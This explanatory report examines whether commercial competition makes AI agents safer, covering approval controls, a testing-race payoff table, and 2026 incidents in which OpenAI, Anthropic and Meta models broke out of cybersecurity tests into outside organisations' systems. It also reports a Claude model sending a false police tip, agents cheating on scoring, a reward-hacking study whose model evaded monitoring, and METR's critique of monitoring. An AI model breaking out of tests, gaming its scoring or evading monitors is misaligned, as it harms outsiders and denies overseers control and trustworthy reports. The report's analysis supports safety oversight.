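Missing information doesn't prove that a company did no testing. Some vendors may share results privately with large customers, and some may have published more since the index closed. But a small shop choosing an agent can't use results that are kept private.

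### What useful controls have in common

The more useful controls in these studies address a specific failure, and someone has measured whether they work. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested Anthropic's automatic check with simulated attacks and gave Anthropic some of the successful ones. After Anthropic strengthened the check, Apollo tested it again, including on attacks Anthropic had never seen. Anthropic reports that the share of attacks the check missed fell from 12% to 7%. The unseen attacks matter most, because a vendor can always improve its score on attacks it already knows.

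| Control | Mostly decorative when | More likely to prevent failures when |
|---|---|---|
| Human approval | One person clicks through hundreds of similar requests | Requests are rare, show the consequences and come before anything irreversible |
| Certificate | It confirms that a policy or product exists | An independent auditor tests limits on the agent that the company uses every day |
| Safety test | It covers only attacks, or only the underlying model | It includes ordinary tasks with the agent's real tools, and the vendor fixes what it finds and tests again |

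A deployer can cheaply test its own approval step with the method from Anthropic's experiment. The shoe shop could add 20 fake double refunds to the month's requests, with the payments blocked, and count how many the employee stops. If the employee stops three, they are doing about as well as the testers did, and the shop should spend its money on rejecting duplicates automatically. The employee may pay more attention after learning about the fake refunds, which would make the measurement less accurate but improve the control.

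## Competition, and failures that customers do not pay for

A certificate can mislead a buyer for a while, but the buyer also sees how an agent performs at work. Competition for customers could therefore make agents safer even where audits and contracts don't. Its effect on harm to people who aren't customers is much less clear. In the summer of 2026, three leading AI companies disclosed that their models had broken into outsiders' computer systems.

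### Reliability as a selling point

Companies buy agents mainly to save employees' time, and an unreliable agent saves little of it. Suppose an employee who costs $60 an hour needs an hour for a task that an agent does for $5. If the employee has to spend 40 minutes checking the agent's work, the company saves $15. If checking takes only 10 minutes, the company saves $45, so it should be willing to pay up to $30 more per task for an agent that needs less checking.

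Reliability matters even more for long tasks. If an agent has a 1% chance at each step of making an error that it doesn't correct, it will complete a 100-step task without such an error only 37% of the time. If the chance is 0.1%, it will do so 90% of the time. A vendor that wants to sell agents for longer jobs has to make them more reliable first.

This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that poorly controlled AI will not make business sense. Bengio and colleagues also note that malfunctions can erode trust and slow adoption. On this view, vendors rarely have to choose between a good product and a safe one, because an agent that follows instructions, stays within its permissions and reports honestly on its work is both easier to sell and less dangerous.

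There is less evidence that buyers pay for safer agents. The Economist reported that misbehaviour was putting users off, and some large customers now ask for performance warranties. But the best-known victims of deleted databases kept using AI, and there seem to be no published figures on whether agents with fewer serious failures sell for more.

Buyers also judge reliability by their own goals. The assistant that took a stranger's place on a gym waiting list did what its user wanted, and a more reliable version might do so more often. Competition rewards a vendor for preventing that kind of harm to others only if customers object to it or someone makes the vendor pay.

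### Why a careful vendor can lose sales

The opposing argument is that testing delays a release, and delay can cost sales. Suppose two vendors each expect to earn $100 million from a new model. Testing it properly costs $10 million. A vendor that tests while its rival doesn't also loses $20 million in sales to the rival. Each untested release leads to failures that damage trust in AI generally, which costs both vendors $15 million. One vendor's earnings then depend on both decisions:

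| | Rival tests | Rival skips testing |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor tests | $90 million | $55 million |
| Vendor skips testing | $105 million | $70 million |

Whatever the rival does, the vendor earns $15 million more by skipping the tests. Both vendors therefore skip them and earn $70 million each, although they would earn $90 million each if both tested. If each untested release also did $50 million of damage to outsiders, the numbers in the table would stay the same.

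The result depends on how many sales a vendor loses by releasing late. If customers were willing to wait for a tested model, the careful vendor would keep its $20 million in sales, and testing would be the better choice by $5 million whatever the rival did. Competition can also raise spending on safety when having fewer accidents wins customers, as in Tsoy's model. So the race is most harmful where customers care a lot about having the newest model and can't tell how well the vendor tested it.

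Governments can face the same choice if they see AI as a contest between countries. Bengio and colleagues add that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but that evidence on how well these work in the long term is limited. They cite a study that found companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments unevenly.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) contains some evidence for both sides. It admits that by the spring of 2026 the company was producing training environments (sets of practice tasks with automatic scoring) faster than it could check them. In April the company stopped all changes to them for about a month, though no regulator had ordered it to. It found problems in more than 10% of the environments and repaired those before using them again.

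### Models that broke into outside systems

AI companies test how well their models can break into computers, partly to decide what safeguards a model needs before release. They usually run these tests on isolated machines with some of the normal protections switched off.

In July, OpenAI's models got out of such a test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that agents were looking for answers to test problems they couldn't solve. They reached the internet and obtained some private data by breaking into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. They also took control of part of OpenAI's own research systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that the agents reached a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs and a user's account on another service.

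The agents' persistence, which customers usually want, made this much worse. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 problems, and some of these may have had no solution. Those 198 made up 93% of the problems the agents discussed with one another during the break-in. In many cases the agents had found the right answer days earlier but kept going because they had misjudged how OpenAI would score the test.

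OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that three Claude models broke into the systems of three organisations. In the most serious case, the model reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with the outside partner that built the tests had left the connection open. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, a wider search found a fourth incident, and all four occurred in tests built by the same partner.

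In August, Meta disclosed a similar case, which CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing* counted as the third in recent weeks. Its model broke into an unidentified company and changed the company's internal systems after an error in the test setup, according to The Korea Times' *Meta's AI model hacked another company during testing, The Information reports* (2026).

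None of the affected organisations had agreed to take part in these tests. Claims Journal described the incidents as causing no reported damage, which is weak reassurance because the first two organisations Anthropic reached had not noticed the break-ins. They also had to spend time repairing their systems. OpenAI's customers, by contrast, lost no data or service, so they had little reason of their own to complain or leave.

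Both OpenAI and Anthropic protected their customers better than they protected outsiders from their tests. OpenAI later found in an experiment that its models' tendency to attack the systems around them could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with the software and instructions it uses for ChatGPT. Anthropic said the safeguards on its released models would have blocked what its models did during the tests. This is good evidence that companies can make agents much safer when building a product. It also fits the pessimistic prediction that companies take less care where customers don't bear the loss.

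The companies had a legitimate reason to remove some protections, because a test of what a model can do isn't very informative if a filter blocks its attempts. But that doesn't explain the lack of monitoring. OpenAI already monitored many of its training runs and most of its internal coding agents, and it could have monitored this test without changing the result.

### What the companies changed

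OpenAI moved risky work to more isolated machines, restricted internet access and required monitoring when its stronger models use tools in tests or training. It also paused some training of models it intended to release. In late August its largest planned training run was still on hold, and it said the cost and delays to its research were significant.

OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face. That estimate is probably generous, because OpenAI had already used what it learned from the incident to improve the monitor. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it. A security tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, but Axios reports that the staff on call decided they didn't need to stop the test. Under OpenAI's new procedure, staff should pause the work after a severe alert unless they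 can show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. This is an improvement because it makes stopping the default when staff are unsure.

Anthropic paused its outside partners' cybersecurity tests of unreleased models until it had new protections. It built an automatic check that blocks a model's attempt to escape, ends the task and alerts a person. It also asked its partners to keep tests offline by default, check the isolation before each test and make sure the problems have solutions.

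Anthropic had already moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy in the spring and paused work on most new product features. But it admits that this effort missed evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a model failure. A month later it blamed both, and said its models had explained away signs that the targets were real and had been willing to do harm to complete a narrow task.

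More problems came to light in October. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Claude had submitted real forms and bypassed website restrictions during tests and internal use. In one case, Claude sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders (Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, October 2026). The police marked it as spam but objected that Anthropic had taken two months to detect and report it.

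Anthropic then suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This is a stronger measure than another warning in the instructions because it protects outsiders even when nobody is watching the agent. However, customers' agents use the live internet, and an offline test may miss the mistakes they make there. The suspension also doesn't cover the part of the problem that came from Anthropic's internal use of Claude.

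OpenAI and Anthropic made most of these changes within weeks, much faster than Amazon made its cloud protections standard. Customers had hardly any losses, so those losses can't explain this. OpenAI had its own reasons to improve security, since it had suffered some of the damage itself and was preparing a more capable model. Publicity and the prospect of government action probably also mattered.

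### How states and the European Commission responded

Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August, as Gold (2026) reported in *OpenAI subpoenaed by Alabama attorney general over Hugging Face hack*. A coalition of 15 states also demanded more information from the company, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

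California went further and sued OpenAI in November. The state alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*), and accuses the company of deceiving the public about its safeguards and obstructing the investigation. OpenAI replied that it had published a detailed report, paid for an independent one and notified the organisations affected. It also complained that the lawsuit singled it out for a problem that every major AI company had found.

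The state wants $2,500 for each violation, as well as compensation for victims and a court order against the practices. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the penalty would be only $200,000. It could be much larger if the court counted each person OpenAI allegedly misled. The court order may matter more than the money to a company of OpenAI's size.

The European Commission has greater financial power because it can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales, or $300 million for a company that sells $10 billion a year. In October it asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information. Euronews described this as the first test of the Commission's power to enforce the AI Act in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal investigations could begin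 in December or January.

But the AI Act exempts research, and lawyers disagree about whether it covers incidents that happened during internal tests. Stanciuc's account includes the argument that the companies may still have failed to assess their risks properly. If the exemption applies, the Act won't cover harm that a company's internal tests do to outsiders, and the market won't penalize it either, because customers don't bear that harm.

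### Whether commercial repairs reduce misalignment

Misalignment means that an agent pursues aims its makers did not intend. A coding agent that deletes a database because of a confusing file name may simply have made a mistake. An agent that breaks into another company to cheat on a test has a more serious problem, and a vendor could fix many mistakes like the deleted database without fixing that problem.

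Some commercial failures and safety failures have the same cause. Training can teach a model to cheat for a high score, for example by making a test pass without making the program work. That produces bad code for customers, and it may also produce more dangerous behaviour. To study this, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real training environments in which models had cheated or could cheat. In simulations, the model attacked outside systems, tampered with its own scoring and repeatedly tried to get around monitoring. The same model without this training, and several of the models Anthropic sells, misbehaved less.

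So a vendor that fixes its training environments to make its models cheat less when they write code could also reduce misalignment. This is the best evidence that commercial pressure could reduce deeper risks, but it comes from simulations by Anthropic, which has an interest in the answer. Anthropic also doesn't think that cheating in training is the only cause of misalignment.

Customer complaints may lead to much narrower repairs, however. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues, May 2026), an Anthropic study of older Claude models, compared several kinds of training. Training a model directly on cases like those in a test of misbehaviour improved its score on that test, but not its results on separate audits. Training it to advise people on ethical dilemmas worked better, and cut its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Training on documents about the principles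 Anthropic wants Claude to follow, and on stories about AIs that behave well, also helped.

Training an agent on examples of deleted databases after customers complain about deletions resembles the training that failed to carry over. The comparison is loose because the study didn't examine commercial failures, but it suggests that a vendor could fix every failure its customers report and still have an agent that behaves badly in new situations. Anthropic's alignment blog mentions substantial progress on an older test in which models resorted to blackmail, but it also presents newer cases in which agents altered records or hid a code change.

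Limits on access don't depend on the agent's motives, so they could help with both problems. But a limit that works against mistakes may fail against an agent that looks for a way around it. Suppose each attempt to get through a barrier has a 0.1% chance of success. An agent that runs into the barrier once by accident will almost certainly be stopped, but if agents make 1,000 separate attempts, there is a 63% chance that at least one will succeed. OpenAI's agents got out of their test by combining several previously unknown flaws.

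Customers are also unlikely to notice misalignment if the agent hides it. Outside reviewers have difficulty too, even with much better access. METR (October 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, not because of safeguards or alignment training. Its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* called the company's evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples left out of the public version, it thought the company's monitoring was weaker than it had appeared.

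This is a serious problem for the optimistic case. Customers pay for more capable agents, so competition steadily removes the limitation that METR thinks keeps the risk low. Customers may also give more reliable agents more access and less supervision. Unless alignment and safeguards improve at least as quickly, a product could delete fewer databases each year while the risk of a much larger failure grows.

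### Requests for outside help with pacing

Some employees of AI companies have concluded that competition won't solve this. In July 2026 more than 1,100 of them signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, in which AI does more of the work of building its successors.

Anthropic, some of whose senior leaders signed the letter, distinguishes a company's decision to put safety ahead of speed from an arrangement that stops companies from racing one another. It wants a lawful and verifiable arrangement of this kind. In the example of the two vendors, such an arrangement would let both test and earn $90 million. It would need to be verifiable because each vendor could still gain $15 million by secretly skipping the tests, and lawful because competition law may restrict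 agreements between rivals.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in September, with support from the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind and from Elon Musk. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposed compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block risky training. He also proposed that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

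Critics suspect that the companies want rules that protect their own position. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation to serve itself. The concern is reasonable, because the largest companies could easily afford a rule that kept smaller rivals out of the market. If outside testing cost $20 million, for example, it would take 0.2% of revenue at a company with $10 billion in sales, but 20% at one with $100 million.

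But self-interest doesn't explain the whole proposal. A waiting period after a much stronger model would mainly slow the companies that are ahead, and Amodei would also let the government stop their training. Lawmakers could exempt small companies from the most expensive requirements. The charge of regulatory capture is a good reason to examine whom each rule would burden, but it doesn't show that competition already gives companies enough time for safety.

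The companies' conduct is mixed evidence of how serious they are about the request. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had both slowed or paused some training and releases, but that neither was stopping. This fits companies that believe the risk is real but fear losing ground to a rival, and it fits equally well companies that want credit for caution while giving up little. Their support for pacing will therefore be more convincing if they accept rules that let an outsider stop their work.
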